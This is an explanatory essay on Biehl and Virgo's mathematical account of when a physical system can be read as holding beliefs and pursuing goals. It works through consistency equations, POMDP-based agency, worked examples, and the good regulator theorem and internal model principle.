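# When a physical system counts as an agent: the account of Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo

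## When can a physical system's states be read as beliefs?

Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo have developed a mathematical account of when an observer can describe a physical system as an agent, meaning a system that has beliefs and goals, updates its beliefs as information comes in, and takes the actions that serve its goals according to those beliefs. People describe each other this way, and also dogs, chess programs and thermostats. But a physical description lists only states and the rules by which one state follows another, and none of the states is labelled a belief. Biehl and Virgo ask what conditions the states and rules must meet for a description in terms of beliefs and goals to fit them. In the summary of a project funded by the John Templeton Foundation, they start from the idea that observers have some freedom in applying such descriptions, but not complete freedom. Some systems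 can be consistently interpreted as agents, perhaps in several ways, and others can't.

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) asked when a system's internal states can be read as beliefs about something outside it. They left goals and actions for later work, which builds on their answer.

### From prediction to consistency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an earlier answer to this question with the *intentional stance*, a method of predicting what a system will do. Someone using it treats the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) contrasts this with the physical stance, which means predicting behaviour from a system's physical make-up and the laws of physics.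 On his view, a system has beliefs in the fullest sense if much of its behaviour can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance, and nothing more is required.

Successful prediction alone seems too weak a test for belief. Dennett imagines treating a lectern as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. The intentional stance then correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. He excludes the lectern because the prediction adds nothing to what everyone already knew. But that reply makes belief depend on the predictor's ignorance, and Dennett discusses an objection from Robert Nozick on this point. Martians who could predict every human movement from particle physics would gain no predictive power from the intentional stance, which suggests that humans would have no beliefs from the Martian point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians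 would miss a real pattern. A person can order the same 500 shares through indefinitely many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, and a physicist who tracks only particles does not see what those movements have in common.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer, like the Martians, already knows the system's dynamics ("admittedly a strong assumption", they write). The observer can therefore predict the system without attributing beliefs to it. Biehl and Virgo ask whether the known dynamics are consistent with reading the states as beliefs, meaning that the observer can assign a belief to each physical state so that, whenever the system moves from one state to the next, the assigned beliefs change as a rational believer's would.

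This question has a definite answer for any proposed assignment, and the answer doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The drawback is that Dennett's reason for dismissing the lectern no longer applies. An object with a single state also passes the new test, with a belief that never changes.

### Machines, models and interpretation maps

The physical side of the account is a *machine*, a system with internal states m, inputs s, and a rule μ that gives the next state from the current state and input at each discrete time step. If the rule involves chance, μ is a *Markov kernel*, a function that assigns to each element of one set a probability distribution over another set. Here it assigns to each pair of state and input a distribution over next states, and μ(m′ | m, s) is the probability that a machine in state m moves to state m′ on receiving s. An observer could in principle measure μ by feeding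 the machine inputs and recording what it does.

Everything else belongs to the interpretation, and the observer supplies it:

- The *hidden state* h is the unobserved variable that the beliefs are about. It need not exist physically.
- The *model kernel* κ is an assumed rule for how the hidden state behaves. The number κ(h′, s | h) is the probability that a hidden state h changes to h′ and produces the input s as it does so.
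- The *interpretation map* ψ assigns a belief to each internal state. The number ψ(h | m) is the degree of belief in h that the observer attributes to the machine in state m.

Formally ψ is a Markov kernel too, but it works like a look-up table that gives a probability distribution for each physical state, and it doesn't describe a random process. Virgo and colleagues use the term *reasoner* for a machine together with one consistent choice of ψ and κ.

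The states need not look like probability distributions. For example, the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, stores the parameters of a bell curve, and that curve is the belief. Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, treats it as a particularly important example of filtering with stored parameters. With a Kalman filter, an engineer has decided beforehand what the numbers mean, whereas the 2021 paper starts from the machine alone and examines which meanings would fit.

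### The consistency equation

Take a machine in state m. The attributed belief ψ and the model κ together imply a forecast of the next hidden state and the next input. To get it, multiply the belief in each current hidden state h by the probability that h leads to h′ and s, then add up over h. Adding up over h′ as well leaves a forecast of the input alone; call this q(s | m). Now the input s arrives and the machine moves to m′. When the sets involved are finite, the *consistency equation* requires that

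Σₕ ψ(h | m) κ(h′, s | h) = q(s | m) ψ(h′ | m′)

for every m, s and h′, and for every next state m′ that the machine can actually reach, meaning that μ(m′ | m, s) > 0.

The equation has the same form as the identity P(h′, s) = P(s) P(h′ | s). The equation's left-hand side is the prior probability that the hidden state becomes h′ and the input is s. On the right, q(s | m) is the prior probability of the input, and ψ(h′ | m′) takes the place of the posterior, the belief in h′ after seeing s. If q(s | m) is positive, dividing by it gives Bayes' rule in its usual form.

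The last term differs from its textbook counterpart, P(h′ | s), which has no value until someone computes it by division. Here the observer has already fixed ψ for every state of the machine, including m′, so ψ(h′ | m′) has a value before any input arrives. The equation holds only if the physical transition ends in a state whose assigned belief is the one that Bayes' rule requires.

Division fails when q(s | m) = 0. Virgo and colleagues call such an input *subjectively impossible*, because the attributed belief gives it probability zero. Both sides of the equation are then zero, so it doesn't constrain what the machine does next. Their example is a machine with three states and two possible inputs, interpreted under a model in which the input reveals which of two hidden states is the true one. One machine state stands for even odds, and each of the other two stands for certainty in one hidden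 state. From the undecided state, each input leads to the matching certainty. If the machine is in a state of certainty and receives the input its belief rules out, it may move to any state, even at random, and the interpretation still counts as consistent. Virgo and colleagues regard this as the weakest assumption available and mention stricter alternatives, such as leaving the belief undefined after an impossible input.

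The equation covers a single step. Virgo and colleagues prove that, for deterministic machines, if every step satisfies the equation, then the belief attributed after a whole sequence of inputs is a correct conditional of the starting belief given that sequence.

So far the hidden state may change from step to step, and inference of that kind goes by the name of Bayesian filtering. If the hidden state stays fixed, the model shrinks to a probability κ(s | h) for each input, and the equation becomes

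ψ(h | m) κ(s | h) = q(s | m) ψ(h | m′),

which matches p(h) p(s | h) = p(s) p(h | s) term by term. For a deterministic machine this is also the definition of a *conjugate prior*. Statisticians use the term for a family of distributions that updating never leaves, so that learning from data only means changing a few parameters. The statistician begins with a model and a family and works out how the parameters should change. As Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, describe it, the 2021 paper inverts this: it begins with a rule for changing parameters and asks whether any model and family fit.

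### A counter that weighs two coins

One example in the 2021 paper is a deterministic counter that is simple enough to check by hand. Its inputs are +1 and −1, and its state k is the number of +1 inputs so far minus the number of −1 inputs.

To read k as a belief, suppose that someone is tossing one of two coins and sending in the results. Coin A gives +1 with probability 0.75 and coin B gives +1 with probability 0.25. The hidden state is which coin it is, and it never changes. Let the belief in coin A be 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ), which amounts to odds of 3ᵏ to 1. (The formula printed in the paper has its exponents reversed and a stray factor of two, so that the two beliefs add up to one half.)

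| State k | Odds, A to B | Belief in coin A | Predicted chance of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.300 |
| −1 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.700 |

At k = 1, the belief in coin A is 0.75, so the predicted chance of +1 is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. If +1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.5625/0.625 = 0.9. The counter moves to k = 2, to which the table also assigns 0.9. If −1 arrives, the posterior is 0.1875/0.375 = 0.5, and the counter moves to k = 0, to which the table assigns 0.5. The table agrees with Bayes' rule at every k, because a +1 is three times as likely under coin A as under coin B and therefore triples the odds, while a −1 divides them by three. The counter's states therefore match the beliefs of a Bayesian reasoner exactly, even though the counter only adds and subtracts.

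The counter's states can also be read as other beliefs. If the two coins instead give +1 with probabilities p and 1 − p, a +1 multiplies the odds on the first coin by p/(1 − p) and a −1 divides them by the same amount. State k can then be read as odds of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ for any p strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing in how the counter works favours one value of p over another. With p = 0.9, state 1 means a belief of 0.9 in the first coin. With p = 0.5, the coins are identical and every state means even odds. This is a *trivial interpretation*, one that attributes the same belief to every state.

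However, the dynamics do rule out some readings. For example, the counter can't be read as weighing the 0.75 coin against a fair one, unless it begins with certainty about the coin. One +1 and one −1 together are evidence for the fair coin, because they multiply the odds on the biased coin by 1.5 and then by 0.5, or 0.75 overall. But they also return the counter to its original state, and a single state can't represent two different beliefs. A machine that kept separate totals of +1 and −1 would allow more readings. Virgo and colleagues show that such a machine can represent a belief about a coin whose bias could be anything. It also allows the two-coin reading that works for the simpler counter, because one can subtract one total from the other.

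*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) calls the 2021 conditions "relatively weak, at least in formal terms". Any deterministic machine meets them if we take the hidden state to be a copy of the machine, driven by the same inputs, and read each of the machine's states as certainty that the copy is in that same state. The counter, for example, can be read as knowing the count on a second, identical counter. If the machine has more than one state, this interpretation also counts as nontrivial. We therefore learn little from the fact that a deterministic machine meets the conditions unless we also look at the interpretation under which it does so.

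Dennett faced a version of this problem with his thermostat, which could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states have no rich meaning of their own. He thought that richer connections to the world would narrow the options until, for a complex enough system, only one reading was workable in practice, though others would always remain possible in principle. The consistency equation does not narrow the options this way. The 2021 paper leaves open that some wider context, such as a designer's intention, might pick out one interpretation. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) say more firmly that the observer chooses the interpretation, and that if it makes sense to ask which one is correct, the question is about something outside the system.

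### Consistent beliefs can be false

The consistency equation contains only μ, ψ and κ, where κ is the model the observer attributes to the machine. It therefore doesn't depend on what actually produces the inputs. The two-coin interpretation of the counter would be just as consistent if there were no coins and the inputs came from a light sensor or a turnstile.

In such a case, the attributed beliefs can be badly wrong even though every update obeys Bayes' rule. If the counter receives the tosses of a fair coin, which neither hypothesis allows for, its state moves up and down at random, and after 10,000 tosses its typical distance from zero is about 80. At k = 80, the attributed odds on coin A are 3⁸⁰ to 1, or more than 10³⁸ to 1, although that hypothesis is false. Given enough time, the count will pass back through zero and the attributed belief will favour coin B just as strongly.

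Virgo and colleagues deliberately do not require κ to match the system's surroundings. A system that reasons well in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences are mistaken, and they want to be able to describe it as reasoning consistently from a wrong model. If κ had to match the surroundings, the interpretation would no longer hold once the system was moved, even though nothing inside it had changed. The free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, also treats internal states as parameters of beliefs, but it derives the model from the real environment.

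They also differ from Dennett, whose first rule for attributing beliefs is to assume that a system believes the relevant truths its experience has made available. He treats false beliefs as exceptions that need a special explanation. He can also explain that a thermostat's belief is about one particular boiler because the thermostat is attached to it. The consistency equation includes no such connection. It requires only that the system's beliefs change coherently, so a system can satisfy it whether or not its beliefs are about anything real.

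### Why noise is a problem

The test is easy for deterministic machines to pass and hard for noisy ones, because μ enters the consistency equation only through the condition μ(m′ | m, s) > 0. The test depends on whether a transition is possible, not on how probable it is, so a one-in-a-billion fault counts as much as normal operation.

Suppose that every transition is possible: from any state, under any input, the machine has some chance of ending up in any state. Fix a state m. The forecast probabilities q(s | m) add up to one, so at least one input s has positive probability. For that input, the consistency equation gives

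ψ(h′ | m′) = Σₕ ψ(h | m) κ(h′, s | h) / q(s | m)

for every state m′, since the machine can reach all of them. But m′ does not occur on the right-hand side. The attributed belief must therefore be the same in every state, and only trivial interpretations remain. Virgo and colleagues prove this for discrete machines. It follows that a discrete machine has a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions have probability exactly zero.

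Much less noise than that can rule out a particular interpretation. If the counter occasionally misses an input and stays where it is, a +1 input in state 1 usually moves it to state 2 but sometimes leaves it in state 1. Bayes' rule requires a belief of 0.9 after that input in either case. Since state 1 already stands for a belief of 0.75, the two-coin interpretation fails, however rare the misses are.

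In this case, redrawing the boundary of the machine solves the problem. If a miss is treated as a third input, 0, that is equally likely under both coins, it carries no evidence, so the belief should stay the same, and it does. Whether a machine's states can be read as beliefs can therefore depend on where the observer draws the line between the machine and its inputs. The observer makes that choice before doing any of the mathematics.

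Physical systems are noisy, and models of molecules or neurons often give every transition some probability, however small. Taken literally, a discrete model of that kind admits no non-trivial beliefs under this definition, even if the system tracks its surroundings very well. Engineers can avoid this problem for digital computers by describing them as deterministic, but that is an idealisation, since hardware occasionally fails. One could relax the definition by requiring the attributed beliefs only to be close to the Bayesian posterior. Virgo and colleagues expect approximate inference to have its own consistency equations, but leave them to future work. Biehl and Virgo still required exact updating when they added goals and actions in 2022. Updating is also exact in *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (Baltieri and Virgo, 2026), which studies machines whose states are themselves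 probability distributions.

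## When can a system be read as acting towards a goal?

A reasoner's beliefs need not affect anything it does. The two-coin counter, for example, has no outputs. Suppose we make it display the letter A when its count is zero or more and B when the count is negative. It then never names the coin that is less likely according to its attributed belief, which is the best it can do if its goal is to name the right coin. If we swap the letters, its beliefs and their updates stay the same, but it never names the likelier coin. It now pursues that goal poorly, but does the best it can if its goal is to name the wrong coin.

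Describing a system in terms of goals therefore requires a second test, which compares the system's outputs with its beliefs. Biehl and Virgo provided such a test in 2022, using a standard theory of decisions under uncertainty.

### Decision problems with hidden states

A *Moore machine* is a machine that also has an output, which depends only on its current internal state. The counter with letters is an example. We write ω(m) for the output in state m. Under an interpretation, the outputs are the machine's actions a.

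Biehl and Virgo borrow the theory of *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. A POMDP is a decision problem with hidden states, actions, observations and rewards. The model kernel κ now also depends on the action: κ(h′, s | h, a) is the probability that hidden state h changes to h′ and produces the observation s when the agent takes action a. A reward function r(h, a) specifies the reward for each action in each hidden state. The goal is to maximise the expected sum of all future rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

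The agent can't see the hidden state, so its choice can depend only on what it has done and observed. As Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, explains, a probability distribution over the hidden states, updated by Bayes' rule, summarises everything in that history that matters for choosing well. The standard solution therefore treats the belief b as if it were the state of the problem. After action a and observation s, the new belief is

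b′(h′) = Σₕ b(h) κ(h′, s | h, a) / P(s | b, a),

where P(s | b, a), the probability of seeing s, is the numerator added up over all h′. This is Bayes' rule as before, except that the probabilities now depend on the action.

The value V\*(b) of a belief is the most that an agent with that belief can expect to collect from now on. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

V\*(b) = maxₐ [ Σₕ b(h) r(h, a) + γ Σₛ P(s | b, a) V\*(b′) ].

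The first term in the brackets is the expected reward of action a now. The second is the discounted value of the agent's next belief, averaged over the observations the agent might make. The optimal policy π\* assigns to each belief b the action that maximizes the expression in the brackets, or one such action if several tie.

### The definition of an agent

Definition 5 in the 2022 paper sets out when a Moore machine has a *consistent interpretation as a solution to a POMDP*. The observer supplies an interpretation map ψ and a POMDP whose actions are the machine's outputs and whose observations are its inputs. The map and the POMDP must meet two conditions.

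The first is that the beliefs update consistently under the machine's own actions. This is the consistency equation again, with the machine's output inserted into the model:

Σₕ ψ(h | m) κ(h′, s | h, ω(m)) = q(s | m) ψ(h′ | m′)

for every m, s and h′, and every next state m′ that the machine can reach. The change matters because an agent should not mistake the effects of its own actions for news. Someone who turns up a heater and then feels warm has learned little about the weather.

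The second condition is that the machine's output is always the optimal action for its attributed belief:

ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)) for every state m.

An agent, for Biehl and Virgo, is a machine together with an interpretation that meets both conditions.

The two conditions depend on each other. The Bellman equation defines the best action on the assumption that the agent will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the machine's attributed beliefs changed in some other way, π\* would be based on future beliefs that the machine would not have. Proposition 1 of the paper rules this out by showing that, after any input to which the attributed belief gives positive probability, every state the machine can move to carries exactly the belief b′ that the update formula gives for the optimal action. After a subjectively impossible input, the machine may still do anything. The proof divides the first condition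 by q(s | m) and then uses the second to replace ω(m) with π\*(ψ(m)). It follows that V\*(ψ(m)) is a correct value function on the machine's own states.

The reward appears only in the second condition, and the machine never observes it. It is part of the observer's description, like the hidden state. Optimality, like consistency, doesn't depend on the real environment, because π\* is optimal for κ and r, which the observer chose. The lettered counter still qualifies as acting optimally even if its inputs come from a turnstile.

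Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same behaviour. The observer can describe the counter with swapped letters as wanting to name the wrong coin, or as wanting to name the right coin but having the two mixed up, so that it treats each +1 as evidence for B. Both readings satisfy Definition 5. McGregor and colleagues make the general point that an observer must already know an agent's beliefs to infer its preferences from its choices, and must know what it values to infer its beliefs.

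### Sondik's two-state problem

Biehl and Virgo illustrate the definition with a problem from Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, presents it as a marketing problem. In hidden state 1 consumers prefer a company's brand, and in state 2 they don't. The company sees only whether they buy its product (input 1) or not (input 2). It can market a luxury version (action 1) or a standard one (action 2). Biehl and Virgo print these numbers:

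| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that state 1 is followed by state 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that state 2 is followed by state 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of input 1 if the new state is 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance of input 1 if the new state is 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Reward" in state 1 | 4 | 0 |
| "Reward" in state 2 | −4 | −3 |

The internal state of Biehl and Virgo's machine is a number m between 0 and 1. Under ψ, m is the degree of belief that the hidden state is 1. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. When m is below 0.1188, the next state is 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2 after input 1 and 2 − 20/(15 − 3m) after input 2. For example, from m = 0 the machine moves to 0.25 after input 1 and 0.667 after input 2.

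We can check these values starting from m = 0, which means certainty that the hidden state is 2. The machine takes action 1, so the new hidden state is 1 or 2 with probability 0.5 each. The probability of moving to state 1 and producing input 1 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and for state 2 it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. After input 1, the belief in state 1 should be 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. For input 2, the two products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the belief in state 1 should be 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. Both values match the machine's, and the first condition also holds at every other m.

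The second condition holds only if we read the "rewards" as costs. At m = 1, the machine is certain of state 1 and takes action 2, which is worth 0, although action 1 is worth 4. Action 2 does make state 1 more likely at the next step, but not by enough to make up for the lost 4. If the numbers are costs to minimise, this choice makes sense, and so does the choice of action 1 at m = 0, where its cost of −4 is lower than the alternative of −3. This reading fits Sondik's paper, which is about minimising discounted costs.

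A smaller mismatch is that both of the 0.2 entries for action 1 are 0.8 in Hansen's version of the data. With his numbers, his discount factor of 0.9 and the cost reading, the values of the two actions cross near 0.119, which matches the machine's switching point. With the numbers in the table above, they cross near 0.164. The machine's transitions follow the printed table but its switching point follows the original problem, so it takes the wrong action for beliefs between 0.1188 and 0.164. Starting from m = 0, it reaches one such belief, 0.127, after receiving input 2 twice. Restoring the original probabilities and recalculating the transitions would repair the example. Such machines exist regardless of this example, because a machine whose states are the beliefs of a solved POMDP meets the definition.

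The example also depends on the machine being unable to observe its payoffs. Action 1 yields 4 in one hidden state and −4 in the other, so a machine that observed this payoff would know for certain which state it had just been in and would need quite different beliefs.

### Almost every deterministic machine is an agent

Definition 5 looks demanding, but the observer chooses the POMDP as well as the map, and that leaves a great deal of room. The interpretation that gives any deterministic machine beliefs about a copy of itself extends easily to goals. Take a deterministic Moore machine with finitely many inputs, and write g(m, s) for the state that follows m on input s. Then choose the following:

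- The hidden state h is the state of a copy of the machine.
- ψ assigns to each state m certainty that h = m.
- κ draws the input s from a fixed distribution that gives every input positive probability, and moves the copy from h to g(h, s), whatever the action.
- r(h, a) is 1 if a = ω(h) and 0 otherwise.

A push-button lamp, for example, has two states, on and off. Its output is to shine or stay dark, and a press switches its state. The model gives a press and no press a probability of 0.5 each. ψ assigns the off state certainty that the copy is off, and the on state certainty that the copy is on. If a press comes while the lamp is off, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5/0.5 = 1 that the copy is on. The press also turns the lamp on, and the certainty ψ assigns to that state matches this result, as required. The same holds for the other three combinations of state and input.

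The actions don't affect the copy or future inputs, so the best action is the one with the highest reward now, which is to shine when the copy is on and stay dark when it is off. With γ = 0.9, the lamp receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total value of 10, and a single departure from its actual behaviour would reduce this to 9. Both conditions hold, so under this interpretation the lamp is an agent whose goal is to shine exactly when another lamp is on.

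The argument about the lamp applies to every deterministic Moore machine with finitely many inputs, so each is an agent under some interpretation. Dennett's lectern also counts as an agent if we interpret it as being rewarded for staying where it is.

The construction fails if the machine's transitions are random, for the same reason that the two-coin reading fails when the counter misses inputs. If one press in ten fails, a press from off can lead to on or to off. ψ would have to assign both states the same posterior, but it assigns them opposite certainties. Making the copy equally unreliable doesn't help, because the posterior would then be 0.9 for on and 0.1 for off, and ψ assigns that posterior to neither state.

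The faulty lamp still has other interpretations. If κ gives a press probability zero, every press is subjectively impossible, and the lamp may respond to it in any way. The observer can then describe the lamp as an agent that is certain nobody will ever press the button. This reading also fails if the lamp flickers, so that it may end up on or off after any input, including no press. Every transition is then possible, so only trivial interpretations remain, which assign both states the same belief. Since π\* gives one action for each belief, the lamp would have to do the same thing in both states, but it shines in only one, so no POMDP fits. More generally, a discrete machine in which every transition is possible can be an agent under Definition 5 only if its output never changes.

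This is an odd place to draw the boundary. A cell or an animal is much more like the flickering lamp than the ideal one, and a definition of agency that includes the ideal lamp but excludes the cell seems to sort systems by how noisy they are.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a closely related result in a framework that considers a system's inputs and outputs but not its internal states. A goal in this framework is to maximise the probability that a success event happens at least once. A behaviour is the unique best one for some combination of environment and goal exactly when it is deterministic. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour leads to a state of "doom", where success never comes. Random behaviours can also be interpreted as optimal, but never as uniquely optimal. McGregor and colleagues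 call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the idea that agents' behaviour has special features by which an observer could recognise them. They suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it is in such an environment will rarely, if ever, be fruitful, but say that their framework has no way to rank one attribution above another.

This problem is less serious for Biehl and Virgo than it looks, because they never claimed to divide systems into agents and non-agents. Their agent is a system paired with an interpretation, so the lamp paired with its copy is a different agent from the lamp paired with a richer interpretation. The definition can still rule out a particular interpretation, which is useful to an observer who has one in mind. But it does not explain why some interpretations seem illuminating and others empty, which is much of what people want to know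 when they ask whether something is an agent.

Biehl and Virgo also present POMDPs as only one way to formalise goals. The choice affects which beliefs count as consistent, as McGregor and colleagues found when they replaced discounted reward with the goal of succeeding at least once. Suppose an agent has already succeeded with probability 0.9. If it has, the world is in condition X, where action A would bring another success. If it hasn't, the world is in condition Y, where only action B brings success. An agent that can't tell X from Y should choose B, because in X it has already met its goal. It therefore acts as if it were certain of Y, although an outside observer with the same evidence would give X a probability of 0.9. In this framework, the natural way to update beliefs is to condition on not having succeeded yet, whether or not that is true. The observer can restore ordinary Bayesian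 updating by redescribing the environment so that success happens at most once.

### The demand for exact optimality

Once the observer fixes the POMDP, Definition 5 requires the machine to take an optimal action in every one of its states. A robot that takes a slightly suboptimal action in a single state fails to meet it, just as a robot that acts at random does.

Real systems have finite memory, so for many problems they cannot act optimally. Hansen notes that some POMDPs have no optimal controller with finitely many states, and *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) gives the possibly infinite size of the optimal policy as one reason why POMDPs are hard to solve. Hansen ran his algorithm on nine test problems with about nine hidden states on average. Five had small optimal controllers. For the other four, the algorithm built controllers with up to several hundred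 states without reaching an optimum.

Even a machine that acts optimally can fail to meet Definition 5, because the first condition concerns its internal states. Hansen's algorithm solves Sondik's marketing problem with a controller that has only three states, so it can hold at most three different beliefs. The exact beliefs in this problem take infinitely many values. After a failure to buy, for example, a run of purchases moves the belief in state 1 ever closer to 0.663 without reaching it. Under Definition 5, then, we can't say that the controller holds the right beliefs about consumers and acts on them, even though its decisions are optimal. We can say that it has beliefs about a copy of itself, because it is deterministic.

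An obvious remedy is to compare a system only with others that have the same limits, such as the same amount of memory. McGregor and colleagues explore this and suspect it may also help separate fruitful interpretations from empty ones. But the system that does best within those limits may not act as it would if it updated its beliefs. They show this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a classic problem in decision theory. In its simplest form, a driver must pass one motorway exit and take the next, but the exits look alike and the driver can't remember whether one has gone by. Always exiting and never exiting both fail. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, and no driver without memory can do better. But after passing the first exit, a driver who had updated their beliefs would always take the next one, while this driver still tosses a coin.

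McGregor and colleagues prove that the link holds whenever the class of permitted systems is closed under splicing. Roughly, this means that a system that switches from one permitted behaviour to another after a particular history still belongs to the class. Classes of systems with a fixed, finite number of memory states generally don't have this property.

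## Must a system that regulates its environment have a model of it?

A thermostat keeps a room close to a set temperature, which is less demanding than solving a POMDP. Control theorists call the thermostat's task *regulation*, which means keeping some quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances. A regulator only has to do well enough, so it doesn't have to be exactly optimal, as Definition 5 requires. But according to a famous slogan from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, regulation still requires a model of whatever is being regulated. Biehl and Virgo examined that slogan in two 2025 papers with Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci. In the second, they prove that an observer can attribute beliefs to any deterministic system that regulates successfully.

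### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The slogan comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They claimed to have shown that anyone who designs a regulator has to build a model, whether or not they intend to. They also concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system takes a random value, a regulator responds to it, and the value and response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its unpredictability, as low as possible. Suppose that, for one value of the system, the regulator sometimes brings about outcome A and sometimes outcome B. It could make outcomes more predictable overall by always choosing whichever is already more common, or either one if they are equally common. An optimal regulator must therefore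 produce a single outcome for each value of the system. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator may choose among them at random, but doing so does not make the outcome more predictable. Without this randomness, the response is a fixed function of the system's value. They call such a regulator a model of the system.

The proof therefore covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby admit that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands", but dismiss the exceptions as unnecessarily complex. Their notion of a model is also very weak. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of anything, so the putter counts as a model of the hole's location.

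Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof also gives the regulator perfect information about the system, so a regulator that merely copies what it sees would count as a model. Ordinary thermostats don't fit the set-up, as Richard Kennaway objects in a comment on Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, because they sense the outcome (the room's temperature) and not the weather that disturbs it. Conant and Ashby knew about regulators that respond to errors, but considered them primitive and concentrated on those that sense the cause of the disturbance.

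The slogan is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, accepts it and gives the thermostat as an example of a regulator that contains a model. But *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes the criticism that the proof does not clearly establish its main claim, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the proof's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

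### The internal model principle

Since the 1970s, control theorists have developed a more careful version of the idea, the *internal model principle*. It concerns a system in which an *environment* produces disturbances and a *controller* acts on the *plant*, the thing that needs regulating. For a heated building, the weather is the environment, the building is the plant and the heating system is the controller.

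Baltieri and colleagues restate the principle for deterministic systems in discrete time, beginning with a definition of a model. One system models another if there is a map f from the states of the original to the states of the model that preserves the dynamics and is surjective, meaning that it reaches every state of the model. For systems without inputs, preserving the dynamics means that

f(u(x)) = v(f(x))

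for every state x of the original, where u is the original's update rule and v is the model's. In other words, we get the same result if we run the original for one step and then apply the map, or apply the map and then run the model for one step. Take a digital clock that shows hours and minutes. The minutes alone are a model of the whole display, because the next minute depends only on the current one. The hours alone are not, because 3:58 and 3:59 show the same hour but lead to different ones.

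The principle, in the form that the control theorists Hepburn and Wonham gave it, rests on four assumptions:

1. The environment runs by itself. The plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant, whose state it receives in full.
2. Regulation succeeds: from any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. From then on, the controller also runs by itself, so that its next state depends only on its current one.
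4. From then on, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

The assumption that the controller runs by itself comes from thinking of controllers that respond only to errors, and so receive no signal when there is no error. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many controllers violate this assumption. For example, if there is noise and the target allows some margin for error, the controller must keep reacting to stay within the margin.

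*Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II* gives the example of a pursuer and a target on a circular track. The target moves one square per step. The pursuer moves with the target if they are on the same square and otherwise waits for it to come round. The example fits the four assumptions if the plant is a light that is on whenever the two are on different squares. The light eventually goes off and stays off. The pursuer then moves one square at every step without needing any signal, and the target's position determines everything else.

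By Theorem II.13, the first three assumptions are enough for the controller, once it runs by itself, to model the whole system. The map just picks out the controller's state from the state of the whole system, which includes the controller. Theorem II.15 adds the fourth assumption, under which the controller models the environment. This is closer to what control theorists usually mean by the principle. In the example, each position of the target then corresponds to one position of the pursuer.

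Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate, and a small change to the example shows why. Suppose the pursuer also carries a dial that turns at its own pace. Unless the dial happens to be synchronized with the target, each target position will occur with several dial positions. The pursuer still follows the target perfectly and still models the whole system. But its full state, including the dial, is no longer a function of the target's position, so Theorem II.15 doesn't apply.

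Both theorems follow quickly from their assumptions. When a reader complained that the principle seemed to assume its own conclusion, Alfred Harwood, who wrote *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation*, agreed that this was about right. The interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions. In *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Harwood adds that a model in this sense needs no causal connection to what it models. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, model each other, even though moving the hands of one doesn't affect the other.

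### From models to beliefs

The map f goes from the original system to the model. Baltieri and colleagues obtain beliefs by reversing this map, so that each state m of the model stands for the set of original states that f sends to m. They treat this set as a *possibilistic belief*, which lists the possible states without giving them probabilities. If only the minutes of a clock are visible, "59" stands for the belief that the time is 0:59, 1:59, 2:59 or any other time ending in 59.

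By Theorem IV.5, these beliefs satisfy a possibilistic version of the consistency equation if neither the original system nor the model has inputs of its own. Every such model therefore has a Bayesian filtering interpretation in which the hidden state is the state of the original system. In the construction, the reasoner receives the current hidden state as its input but does not use it.

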